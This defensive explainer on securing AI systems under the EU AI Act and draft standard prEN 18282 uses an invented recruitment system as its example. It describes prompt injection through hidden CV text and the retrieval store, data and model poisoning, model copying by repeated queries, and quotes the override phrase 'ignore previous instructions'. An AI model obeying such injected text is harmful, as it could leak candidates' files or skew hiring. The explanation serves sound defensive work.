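# Cybersecurity by design for AI systems: threat modelling, secure development and the draft standard prEN 18282

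## What is different about securing an AI system

Cybersecurity by design means working out, before a system is built, how someone could attack it, and building in defences from the start. The practice began with ordinary software, and much of it carries over to AI systems, which are also software. But an AI system usually relies on a model that learned its behaviour from data, and attackers can exploit this in ways that patched servers and strong passwords do not prevent.

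In the European Union, such defences are becoming a legal duty. The 2024 AI Act sets cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems, which are those used for purposes the Act lists, such as recruitment, or in certain regulated products. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard, prEN 18282, to support those requirements.

### The parts of an AI system

The European Commission's *Article 3* gives a broad legal definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The system is the whole product, including the model, data pipelines, interfaces, tools and surrounding software.

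In an invented example, a company sells recruitment software to employers. A classifier scores each CV, and a large language model summarises the CVs, searches past applications and can send e-mail.

The classifier was trained on several years of old CVs, each labelled with whether the candidate got an interview. Anyone who can add records to that collection, or change the labels, can teach the classifier a rule that its developers never wanted. Developers can rarely check every record. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, pointed out that manual quality control can become impossible at the scale of data that machine learning needs.

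To train a model, a program uses the data to adjust a very large set of numbers, step by step, until the classifier's scores match the labels well enough. Many companies take a pre-trained model from somebody else and train it a little further on their own data (fine-tuning). If someone has tampered with that model, the tampering can survive fine-tuning. Importing a third-party model could also let an attacker run programs on the developer's machines, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in their 2023 *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, advise developers to treat such models as untrusted code.

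Training produces a set of numbers called the model's weights. Someone with access to the weights can copy the model or change it by editing them, and a reviewer is unlikely to find the edit by reading through millions of numbers.

During inference, the model scores new CVs. In recruitment, every CV comes from a stranger with a stake in the result. A candidate can word a CV so that it scores far higher than it should, and someone who submits many CVs and sees the scores can learn a lot about the model, perhaps enough to build an imitation.

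Retrieval means fetching stored documents and giving them to the language model along with the recruiter's question. Here the stored documents are past applications, which outsiders wrote. A malicious sentence in one of them can stay there for months before a search retrieves it. The system can also retrieve personal details that this recruiter has no right to see.

Tools are functions that the model can call, such as sending e-mail, and they let it act on its mistakes. A mistake in a summary misleads one recruiter, but if the model has an e-mail tool, the same mistake can send a candidate's file to an outside address.

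The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws the system boundary just as widely in its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The taxonomy notes that researchers have demonstrated attacks under real-world conditions. In one well-known case, small changes to images made a vision model mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that focuses on agentic systems, which act through tools, with comments open until 18 December.

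### Basic vocabulary

An asset is anything an attacker could want to steal, alter or disable. In the recruitment system, the assets include the old CVs, the weights and the system prompt, which is the standing instructions the company gives the language model. NCSC and CISA also count logs and user feedback, as well as the developers' notes on how the system fails, which would be very useful to an attacker.

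Security specialists describe damage to an asset in terms of three properties. Confidentiality means that information does not reach unauthorised people, organisations or processes. Integrity means that the asset is accurate and complete. Availability means that authorised users can access it when they need it. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft text of prEN 18282, adopts these definitions from ISO/IEC 27000, a general information security standard. A leak of old CVs breaks confidentiality, and a falsified score breaks integrity. A flood of enormous CVs that stalls the language model on the day applications close breaks availability.

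A threat is a possible attack, and a vulnerability is the weakness it would exploit. For example, a candidate might hide an instruction in a CV. This threat would exploit the language model's tendency to follow instructions wherever they appear, which is the vulnerability.

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. CEN-CENELEC separately define cybersecurity risk as the size of the loss or disruption from an incident combined with the probability of that incident. The two risks can differ. If a candidate games the classifier, a better-qualified applicant loses the job, but the company that sells the software may lose nothing.

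A measure is any technical or organisational step against a threat. Security people often use "control" to mean the same thing, but in prEN 18282 a control is specifically a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences of an attack over time.

### Why ordinary security does not suffice

Conventional cybersecurity, such as patching, network protection and access management, remains necessary. For example, a thief can take a model's weights from a badly configured server without using any AI technique. Bezombes and colleagues argued that AI is essentially software, so software security measures can transfer to it, but they warned that this transfer has limits. The recruitment system illustrates these limits.

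Suppose the company has done all of the conventional security work well. A candidate then uploads a CV in which they have written, in white text on a white background, an instruction to the language model to recommend an interview. The candidate did not have to break in, because the upload form is meant to accept files from strangers. An access rule could not block this candidate without also blocking all the others.

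An AI system is hard to secure partly because nobody wrote the model's behaviour. If an ordinary program always gives applicants from one town a score of zero, a developer can search for the line of code responsible. The developer cannot do this with the classifier, because its behaviour is spread over all of its weights, and there is no full written specification to compare it with. Models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Bezombes and colleagues observed that a machine learning system cannot reach 100% on both precision (the share of recommended candidates who are in fact suitable) and recall (the share of suitable candidates whom the system recommends), and that it is hard to tell in advance when it will fail. A defender therefore cannot treat every bad score as a sign of attack, and an attacker who wants only a few bad scores can hide them among the system's ordinary errors.

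Language models bring a further problem, which is easiest to understand by comparison with an older one, SQL injection. In SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a database command, which lets the visitor write part of the command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never treats the text as a command.

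A language model has no such separation. The company's instructions, the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV all enter as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the model computes a likely next token from the whole sequence. If the CV contains something that looks like an instruction, the model may act on it, an attack called prompt injection. In a December 2025 article for the NCSC, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C uses a hidden line in a CV as the example and concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

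That is a judgement about current models, and David C presents it as a strong possibility, not a certainty. Developers can make an attack harder by training a model to prioritise its instructions or by marking off the outside text. But these techniques add a distinction between instructions and outside text that the underlying technology lacks. The article advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what they can achieve, above all where the model can call tools. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may be the wrong choice.

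AI models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. A developer can fix an ordinary bug by changing a few lines, testing the change and shipping an update, but this seldom works for a model. Blocking the phrase "ignore previous instructions" leaves many other ways to word the same request. Retraining may remove the fault, but it can change the model's behaviour elsewhere, so NCSC and CISA recommend that providers treat major updates to data, models or prompts like new versions of the product.

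A mathematical proof that NIST (2026) announced in June 2026 points to the same conclusion. It extends to AI the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show the limits of formal proof in mathematics. NIST presents the proof as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. CEN-CENELEC state as a principle of prEN 18282 that no one can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, and they aim for an appropriate level of resilience.

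### Where "by design" comes from

The opposite of security by design is retrofitting, where a company builds and sells a product and adds protection only after somebody has broken in. During design, the recruitment company can easily decide that the language model may draft e-mails but only a recruiter may send them. Two years after launch, when every customer relies on automatic sending, the same decision would require a redesign and lead to many customer complaints.

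The idea of security by design came to AI from general software practice. CISA, the NCSC and partner agencies published "secure by design" principles for software makers before they turned to AI. The main principles are that makers should take ownership of their customers' security outcomes, be transparent and accountable, and make security a priority for their leadership. All three place the burden of security on the maker, who can see inside the product, rather than leaving customers to find the safe settings for themselves.

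In June 2023 Lindy Cameron, then head of the NCSC, warned at Chatham House against retrofitting security into AI systems in years to come. The NCSC recalled her warning when it released the AI guidelines that November. CISA (2023) announced them on 26 November as a joint publication with the NCSC, co-sealed by 23 cybersecurity organisations. The guidelines cover secure design, secure development, secure deployment, and secure operation and maintenance. Most of the advice would suit any software. The additions for AI include assessing AI-specific threats, checking where models and data come from, and restricting the actions an AI component can trigger.

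The guidelines are recommendations. NCSC and CISA acknowledge that following secure-by-design principles takes significant resources throughout a system's life, but they argue that the spending prevents costly redesigns later. This is plausible, but they give no figures, and a company in a hurry to launch may well decide the spending isn't worthwhile unless the law requires it.

### What Article 15(5) requires

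Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit its weaknesses and change its use, output or performance, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. The technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" and, where appropriate, include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for five classes of attack. The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to an annotated online edition of *Article 15*.

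The duty falls on the provider, which is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority in a professional setting. In the example, the software company is the provider and each employer is a deployer. An employer that builds such a system for its own use is both, because the Act counts supplying a system for one's own use as putting it into service.

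The paragraph is about attackers. Accidental errors and faults come under Article 15(4), on robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines this division in detail. On a natural reading, "unauthorised third parties" can include a candidate who is allowed to upload a CV, because that permission does not extend to rewriting the system's instructions.

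The five classes are these:

- Data poisoning is tampering with training data in order to change a model's behaviour. An attacker might plant fake CVs in which one unusual phrase always goes with an interview.
- Model poisoning is tampering with the pre-trained components that a developer builds on. The recruitment company could train on perfectly clean CVs and still inherit a hidden behaviour from a model it downloaded.
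- Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has crafted to make a model err, and their use against a model is also known as model evasion. A candidate might swap a few words, changing nothing that matters to a human reader, and jump from the bottom of the ranking to the top.
- Confidentiality attacks extract or infer training data, model parameters or system prompts, often from nothing more than the model's outputs. A run of careful queries might reveal whether a particular person's CV was in the training data.
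- Model flaws are, roughly, weaknesses in the model itself that an attacker can exploit. The term is vague, and Nolte, Rateike and Finck find no counterpart for it in machine learning research.

The five verbs cover the time before, during and after an attack. Against poisoned CVs, for instance, the company could restrict who may add training records (prevent), look for suspicious clusters among them (detect), take the affected classifier out of use (respond), and retrain it on clean data (resolve). It could also cap the number of records from any one source, so that a repeat attack does less damage (control for). How much a provider must do depends on the circumstances and the risks, and the Act does not set a minimum for each verb.

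The list includes confidentiality attacks, which do not quite fit the rest of the paragraph, because someone who extracts old CVs from the classifier does not alter its use, outputs or performance. CEN-CENELEC's definition of cybersecurity, taken from recital 76 of the Act, is wider and also covers attempts to compromise a system's security properties.

The Act does not name prompt injection, but a hidden instruction in a CV fits its description of an input "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". If the instruction is in the store of past applications, it also resembles data poisoning, which CEN-CENELEC extend to data used during inference or retrieval. The contents list of prEN 18282 has a separate heading for threats related to generative models, after the five classes.

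## What prEN 18282 contains and what legal force it has

The draft of prEN 18282 that CEN and CENELEC sent out for comment in May 2026 is about 55 pages long. A free preview includes the contents list, foreword, introduction and scope, and ends on page 13, partway through the definitions. The requirements begin on page 17 and are available only in the full text, which the German standards institute DIN sells from €149.80. The preview shows which subjects the requirements cover and roughly how many pages each one gets, but its readers have to infer what is required.

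### The sequence of clauses

CEN-CENELEC put the requirements in eight clauses, numbered 5 to 12, which follow the order of the work.

| Clause | Subject | First page | Likely task for the recruitment company (inferred from the headings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cybersecurity framework | 17 | Set out how threats, vulnerabilities and measures connect, and what the security work must achieve |
| 6 | Relevant circumstances | 18 | Describe who uploads CVs, who uses the scores and which assets need protection |
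| 7 | AI-specific vulnerabilities | 20 | Record that the language model tends to obey text inside CVs |
| 8 | Threats | 21 | Record that a candidate could hide an instruction in a CV |
| 9 | Risks | 23 | Decide whether that threat is serious enough to need treatment |
| 10 | Measures | 24 | Choose defences, such as having a recruiter approve every e-mail |
| 11 | Verification and testing | 36 | Attack the system with hostile CVs |
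| 12 | Documentation | 39 | Write up the results and tell employers how to use the system safely |

Many security teams would look for threats before vulnerabilities, but the order probably matters little here because clauses 7 and 8 each end with a heading about links to the other. If the company realises a rival might copy its classifier, it will go back and look for what makes copying easy, and may find that the system shows exact scores to anyone who uploads a CV.

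The risk clause is about a page long. CEN-CENELEC explain in the introduction that the draft does not set up a separate risk management system. A provider feeds its cybersecurity findings into the risk management process for the whole AI system, which another draft, prEN 18228, covers. Clause 11 includes a heading on "life cycle triggers", which suggests that certain events, perhaps retraining or a change of model, oblige the provider to test again.

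Annexes A, B and C are informative, meaning that they give advice. They contain explanations and examples, recommended organisational controls and a list of related standards. The examples of threats and vulnerabilities are in Annex A, so they are not binding. Annex D is normative, so a company that claims to follow the standard must apply it. It covers AI-specific assets in about two pages and is most likely a list against which the company must check its own inventory.

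The last annex, ZA, relates the standard to the requirements of the AI Act. Although it is also formally informative, it matters a good deal for the standard's legal effect.

### Five goals for each class of attack

Clause 10, on measures, takes up about 12 pages, far more than any other clause. It uses the same five headings for each of the five classes of attack in Article 15(5): prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. The preview includes definitions of only two of these. Detecting means identifying an attack or attempted attack during training, deployment or operation. A control, in the narrow sense given earlier, should also let the system keep running at an acceptable level of risk.

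A rival might try to copy the classifier by submitting thousands of CVs and recording the scores. The company could hide scores from candidates (prevent) and watch for accounts that upload long runs of nearly identical CVs (detect). It could suspend such an account (respond) and then close the gap in the interface that leaked the scores (resolve). A permanent cap on uploads per account would limit how much the next attacker learns (control). The cap would also help prevent copying, so it would serve two of the goals.

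The draft covers threats to generative models, including large language models, under a single heading, 10.6, without the five subheadings used for the five earlier classes. The section begins on page 35, one page before the next clause, so it is very unlikely to contain a full set of measures. It may instead refer the provider back to those classes. The draft does define both direct prompt injection, where the attacker types the instruction in, and indirect prompt injection, where the attacker plants it in data that the model will read. Still, the recruitment company would find the least text on the part of its system that can read strangers' documents and send e-mail.

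### Four principles

CEN-CENELEC ask readers to interpret the draft according to four principles. The first is that the draft applies to high-risk AI systems, though providers of other systems can also use it. The second is that it covers only AI-specific cybersecurity risks. The draft does not replace rules on data governance, human oversight or fundamental rights, so a recruitment classifier could satisfy every clause and still discriminate unlawfully.

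The third principle covers techniques that are immature or do not suit every kind of system. If a technique is not "reasonably attainable", the provider can use an alternative measure if it can justify the choice in its technical documentation. The fourth principle is that some risk will always remain, so CEN-CENELEC aim for mitigation that is proportionate, evidence-based and "in line with the state of the art". Because the state of the art changes, a defence that was adequate at launch may not be adequate two years later.

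### How a draft acquires legal force

The draft has no legal force, and its cover carries a warning not to refer to it as a European Standard. Even after publication, a standard is voluntary. Its legal effect depends on a procedure that the European Commission described in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission sends a standardisation request to the standards bodies, and the standard they write in response is called a harmonised standard. The Commission then checks whether the standard reflects the law. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard, called a citation, in the EU's Official Journal.

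A high-risk system that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act that the standard covers, according to the European Commission's summary of Article 40 in its revised request. This presumption of conformity lets the recruitment company rely on having followed the standard, and an authority that disagrees has to explain why that was not enough. Without a cited standard, the company would have to make its own case that its defences are "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

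The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements the standard covers, so a provider would check Annex ZA to see which parts of Article 15 the clauses are meant to address. A provider can also ignore the standard and prove compliance another way, but that is likely to take more work and leave it less certain of the outcome.

If the European Parliament or a member state objects that a standard does not fully satisfy the law, the Commission can keep the standard's citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

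### Missed deadlines and a shortcut

The Commission made its first request for AI standards, M/593, in May 2023, before the AI Act was final. According to a timeline from the Council of the EU, the deadline was April 2025, and CEN and CENELEC missed it. In the second quarter of 2025 the Commission replaced the request with M/613, which reflects the final Act, and moved the deadline to August 2026. At the time, the high-risk rules were due to start that month, so providers would have had almost no time to apply the standards even if the drafters had finished on schedule.

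In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on what they called an exceptional package of measures to make the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two main changes. A small group of experts already active in the work would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the announcement does not name. CEN and CENELEC could also publish a draft without a formal vote if the enquiry on it was positive.

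During the enquiry, national standards bodies collect comments on a draft and vote on it. Normally the drafters then revise the text before a second, formal vote. Under the shortcut, they leave the comments for the next version of the standard. This saves months, but the first version could go into force with faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

prEN 18282 reached its enquiry on 7 May 2026. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's draft gives 27 August 2025 as the due date for that step, so the draft was more than eight months late. In Germany, DIN accepted comments until 15 July. The catalogue gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date, which would just miss the fourth-quarter target.

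The result of the enquiry does not appear to have been made public by early December 2026. Luxembourg's official quality website, Portail Qualité, lists prEN 18282 among the standards still under development. The published standard may closely resemble the May draft if the enquiry was positive, but the January date probably cannot be met if it was negative.

Late in 2025 the Commission proposed a different way to deal with the delay. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that, under the proposal, the high-risk rules would apply only once the necessary standards and other support tools were in place. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which eventually postponed the rules, instead sets fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The recruitment company must therefore comply from December 2027,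 whether or not it has a cited cybersecurity standard to follow.

The timeline of EN 18286, the quality management standard, gives some idea of how long the remaining steps for prEN 18282 could take. EN 18286 specifies how a provider should organise itself to meet the AI Act, whereas prEN 18282 covers defending a particular system. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC expected to open the enquiry on EN 18286 within weeks. They had published the standard by the end of July 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced, and it was the first standard in support of the AI Act to be published. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal in October 2026.

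If prEN 18282 comes out in January 2027 and the Commission again takes about three months, it would cite the standard in April, leaving providers of recruitment systems roughly eight months before their deadline. The three-month estimate is based on only one earlier case, though, and the Commission may need longer to judge a technical standard than a management standard. A cautious provider would start from the draft now and expect to adjust.

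### Conventional cybersecurity and the Cyber Resilience Act

CEN-CENELEC exclude conventional cybersecurity requirements from the draft, saying that they "remain applicable but are outside the scope". In the recruitment system, the draft would cover someone planting fake CVs in the training data but not someone stealing the same data through an unpatched server, even though the company may lose more from the theft.

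There is a good practical reason for this exclusion, since standards for patching, access management and network protection already exist and repeating them would have further delayed a late draft. But it makes the standard's scope narrower than the Commission's original idea. *Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems*, a copy of the work proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, includes wording from a draft of the first request. That draft asked for measures against attacks on both AI-specific assets and "the underlying ICT infrastructure", and asked the drafters to take account of the requirements in the then-proposed Cyber Resilience Act.

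M/613 has since replaced that request, so the difference does not prove that CEN and CENELEC fell short of their current task. Still, following prEN 18282 would support a presumption only about AI-specific attacks, so a provider would need other evidence that its servers, accounts and ordinary software are secure.

The Cyber Resilience Act is one place to find such evidence. It is the EU's general security law for products with digital elements, which means hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Article 12 of that act deals with products that are also high-risk AI systems. It treats them as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act on three conditions:

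- The product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements.
- The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet the requirements for those processes.
- The manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity, the document in which it takes responsibility for compliance, demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

Under the third condition, a manufacturer cannot substitute good patching for defences against poisoned data. It still has to show protection against the attacks in Article 15(5), and it could use prEN 18282 to help do so. Article 12 also leaves the AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements unchanged.

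Not every provider can take this route. The Cyber Resilience Act probably applies if the recruitment company sells software that employers install. It may well not apply if employers only use the system through a website, because the act covers remote services mainly where a product depends on them to perform its functions. The timing is also awkward because most of the act's obligations start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's requirements for recruitment systems. Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are only beginning to appear, and the first came out on 18 November 2026, as the European Commission announced in *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

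### Can the criteria be objective?

In the scope of prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a given goal. These criteria are perhaps the most useful thing the standard could offer, because Article 15(5) sets no thresholds that a company could use to judge, for example, whether it has filtered its training data enough.

Principle 3 seems to weaken the promise. The provider decides that a technique is not reasonably attainable, chooses a substitute and writes the justification. A company under commercial pressure could read "reasonably" as "cheaply". If it can still claim to have followed the standard, it might get the presumption of conformity for a defence that it largely approved itself.

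A rigid rule would be worse. Suppose the standard required a method for finding poisoned records that works well on images but poorly on CVs. The recruitment company would then have to install a defence that does little, or give up on the standard. No known technique fully prevents prompt injection, so a rule requiring full prevention would exclude every language model that reads outside text. Under Principle 3, the justification also goes into the technical documentation, where an authority can challenge it.

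A standard can leave the choice of techniques open and still set objective criteria, if the criteria concern results. For example, it could let the company choose any defence against hidden instructions, provided that attackers in a specified test fail to make the system send an e-mail without approval. Whether prEN 18282 works this way depends mostly on clauses 10 and 11. The heading "Acceptance criteria" (11.9) shares page 39 with the headings on exploitation testing and red-team testing and with the start of clause 12, which leaves no room there for detailed thresholds for each attack. CEN-CENELEC may have put criteria under the individual measures in clause 10, or they may expect each provider to set its own and justify them.

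The legal weight of Principle 3 is also uncertain, because it appears in the introduction, which cannot contain requirements under the drafting rules for European standards. A provider would be unwise to rely on it alone unless the numbered clauses repeat it. The Commission could settle this before it cites the standard, since it told the Ombudsman that it will assess whether the standards offer "a guaranteed level of protection".

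### Who writes the standard

Critics also object to the drafting process. The committee responsible for the AI standards, JTC 21, does not publish its minutes or its experts' affiliations. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, and that it is not responsible for what their standards contain or how they draft them. When the campaigners later asked for documents, Commission officials said they did not directly receive the relevant working group's agendas and minutes and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

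Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work and that the public is entitled to know who writes rules with legal effect. It relied on the *James Elliott Construction* judgment of 2016, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients. It also wanted the committee's minutes and working documents to be public.

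In its reply to the inquiry, the European Commission accepted more responsibility than it had in its earlier letter. It said it monitors the work in detail and reviews every standard before citation. Seven of its officials attend JTC 21 as observers and advise on the law, but they do not draft standards. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts. This oversight may be weaker for cybersecurity than for other subjects, because only one of the seven observers comes from the Commission's cybersecurity and digital privacy unit, and the Commission described that official as less actively involved.

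The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and its review of the finished standards is meaningful. She still made several suggestions on transparency. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) publicised her request that the Commission use its influence on the standards bodies, but she cannot compel the Commission to act.

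The CEN and CENELEC enquiry is open to all stakeholders. For prEN 18282, the two bodies also helped explain the draft to outsiders. *Public Enquiry Seminar* (2026), from the Finnish standards body SFS, advertised a webinar on 22 June about the draft's content and how to comment on it. This only partly answers the charge of secrecy, because people can criticise a text in an enquiry without learning who wanted a particular clause or why. The October 2025 shortcut weakens the answer further. If the enquiry is positive, an outsider who found a serious gap in the draft that summer will have to wait until the next version for a fix.

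## Describing the system and its assets

The recruitment company needs an accurate description of its system before it can work out how someone might attack it. Clause 6 of prEN 18282 calls this step determining the relevant circumstances. The clause's public headings cover scope and operational context, cybersecurity-relevant assets, and operating and deployment circumstances. The clause is about two pages long, so it probably sets out what a provider must describe and leaves the method open.

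Published guidance fills much of that gap. The company states what the system is for and how people might misuse it, then draws a diagram of how data moves and marks where the level of trust changes. It uses the diagram to list the assets and record who can reach each one.

### The recruitment system in full

The company runs its software as an online service for several hundred employers. Candidates upload CVs through a public web portal. A program extracts the text and passes it to the classifier, which returns a score from 0 to 100. Both the candidate and the recruiter see the score.

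The company built the classifier by downloading a free base model from a public repository and fine-tuning it on six years of labelled CVs. Every year it adds the latest applications and interview decisions to the training data and fine-tunes again.

The large language model belongs to an outside supplier, and the company sends it requests over the internet. When a recruiter asks a question, a program called the orchestrator assembles a prompt from the system prompt, the question, the CV and any relevant past applications. Those applications come from a retrieval store. The store also holds embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what each document is about and let a program find similar documents. It contains applications to every employer, and a filter should restrict each recruiter to their own employer's files.

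The model's reply may be a summary or a request to use the e-mail tool. If it is a request, the orchestrator sends the message from the employer's address without human approval. The company keeps a log of all prompts and replies for 90 days so that support staff can look into complaints.

No one has tried to secure this design yet, and parts of it are careless. A good description should make those parts easy to see.

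### Purpose and foreseeable misuse

In the draft's introduction, CEN-CENELEC tie the appropriate level of security to the system's intended purpose, operational context and foreseeable misuse. This system is intended to help recruiters decide whom to interview. An employer's use of the scores to choose whom to dismiss would fall outside that purpose.

Some misuse is easy to predict. A busy recruiter will start rejecting everyone who scores below 60 without opening their CVs. This isn't an attack, but it removes a check that might have caught a manipulated score, so the company should not count on human review when it judges how much damage such a score could do. Another recruiter might search for a colleague's old application out of curiosity. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), warns in its guide to Article 15 that attackers can be legitimate users, for instance people who extract earlier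 users' queries.

It also helps to write down what the system must never do, as Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends. The recruitment company might decide that the system must never send a candidate's file to an address outside the employer's organisation. Because this rule is specific, testers can later check whether the system follows it.

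### Drawing the data flows

A data-flow diagram shows where data enters a system, what happens to it and where it ends up.

*Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) explains the usual notation. Rectangles stand for outside parties such as users, circles for processes, parallel lines for stores and arrows for flows. Dashed lines mark trust boundaries. Large systems need several levels of diagram, starting with one for the whole system and followed by others for its parts.

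A simple way to draw one is to follow a single CV everywhere it goes. In the recruitment system, the CV goes from the portal to the classifier and then into the retrieval store. When a recruiter's search finds it, the CV is added to the recruiter's prompt, which goes to the supplier's servers and into the log. The following year, the CV becomes part of the training data.

A file that a stranger uploads today can help train next year's classifier. Perhaps nobody planned this. The portal team saved the applications, and the data scientists later found them convenient as training data. Anyone who examined the components one at a time would probably miss the connection.

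For systems with a language model, Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* recommends mapping prompt construction, memory access, tool calls, external data and the points where a human gives approval. The company's diagram lacks a human approval point between the language model and the e-mail tool.

### Trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. The upload portal is an obvious case. The others take more judgement to identify, and published examples differ a good deal. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), a study of robots that take instructions through a language model, defines only two boundaries, one around the local server and one around the robot, and leaves the cloud-hosted language model outside both. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare case study, defines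 eight, including separate ones for model management and data logging.

The healthcare study treats every flow across a boundary as a potential attack path and assumes that flows within a boundary are secure. This saves a lot of work, but it makes it very important where the boundaries are drawn. If the recruitment company draws one boundary around everything on its own servers, the flow from the retrieval store to the orchestrator counts as internal, and nobody will examine it even though strangers wrote the documents.

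*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, places one boundary where outside content enters the model's context and another where the model's output reaches anything that can act on it. It treats uploaded documents as hostile, unlike vetted, access-controlled collections. The company's retrieval store has access control, but nobody has vetted its contents, so the company should treat them as hostile too.

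The language model's context contains the company's instructions, the recruiter's question and the candidate's text, which deserve very different levels of trust. Drawing the model as one trusted box is a common mistake that hides these differences. *From Models to Services* (2026) marks a boundary between them but notes that it has "no enforcement point in current models". The company should still draw this boundary, because it shows that enforcement has to happen elsewhere, such as in the orchestrator.

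The weights and system prompt need protection from tampering, and the survey of agents counts them among the components on which the whole system's security depends. But an untampered model can still produce a harmful request after reading a hostile CV. One sign that the design mistakenly trusts the model's requests is an arrow on the diagram from the model to the e-mail tool with no check in between. Another is a developer explaining that the tool accepts a request "because it came from the model".

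### The asset inventory and Annex D

*Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) argues for starting from assets instead of individual attacks, so that defenders can see how both conventional and AI-specific weaknesses affect the same asset. This suits a provider that uses prEN 18282, because that standard leaves conventional security to other standards. When the company lists the old CVs as an asset, it should consider both fake records and an unpatched server.

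If an asset is missing from the inventory, nobody is likely to look for threats to it in the later steps. Annex D, the only normative annex, therefore matters more to a provider than the other annexes. A company that claims to follow the standard probably could not justify ignoring an asset that Annex D requires it to consider.

The preview does not include the contents of Annex D, but some of the defined terms may well appear there, since drafters normally define only terms that they use. CEN-CENELEC define fine-tuning data, inference data and "exposure-restricted data", which would pose an unacceptable risk if unauthorised parties saw it. They also define configuration, which includes system prompts and integration settings.

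The public asset list in OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls* is another clue to what Annex D contains. OWASP AI Exchange is an open AI security project that contributed 50 pages to standards for the AI Act, according to its *AI Security Overview*. The list includes training, validation and test data, model parameters, development documentation, model inputs and outputs, and documents or system prompts that software adds to the input. It has no separate entries for logs or tools, so the company should add both. Annex D may differ from this list, so a provider that intends to follow the standard should buy the full text and check.

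The company's first inventory might look like this. The owner is the party responsible for the asset, which may not be its legal owner.

| Asset | Data flow | Owner | Exposure | Property to protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Past applications and interview decisions to fine-tuning | Data science team | Data scientists directly; candidates and recruiters indirectly | Integrity, confidentiality |
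| Evaluation set | Separate CVs to tests before each release | Data science team | Data scientists | Integrity |
| Base model | Public repository to fine-tuning | Data science team, for its copy | The publisher and anyone who can alter the repository | Integrity |
| Classifier weights | Fine-tuning to scoring server | Data science team | Administrators directly; anyone who sees scores can learn about them | Integrity, confidentiality |
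| System prompt | Orchestrator to supplier | Product team | Developers and the supplier; recruiters may extract it through replies | Integrity, confidentiality |
| Retrieval store and embeddings | Portal to store to prompts | Platform team | Recruiters can search it; candidates can add to it | Confidentiality, integrity |
| Language model service | Prompts to supplier, replies back | Supplier | Anyone who can trigger a request | Availability, integrity |
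| E-mail tool and its credentials | Model reply to orchestrator to recipient | Platform team | Anyone whose text the model reads | Integrity, confidentiality |
| Logs | Prompts and replies to support staff | Support team | Support staff and administrators | Confidentiality, integrity |

For the exposure column, AESIA recommends listing the people involved as well as the assets, then building a matrix of who has access to what. Its worked example is a small company that sells a system for granting public aid. The assets include ten years of past decisions, the model, software libraries and development tools, and the people range from data scientists to sales staff. The company builds the matrix in ordinary office software, which keeps costs low, and shares it on its internal wiki. The matrix would be useful to an attacker, so a wiki that all staff can read may be the wrong place for it.

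A matrix of access rights also does not show indirect influence. Candidates supply the contents of the retrieval store and the training server, even though they have no account on either. The company should therefore record who can affect each asset as well as who can log in to it.

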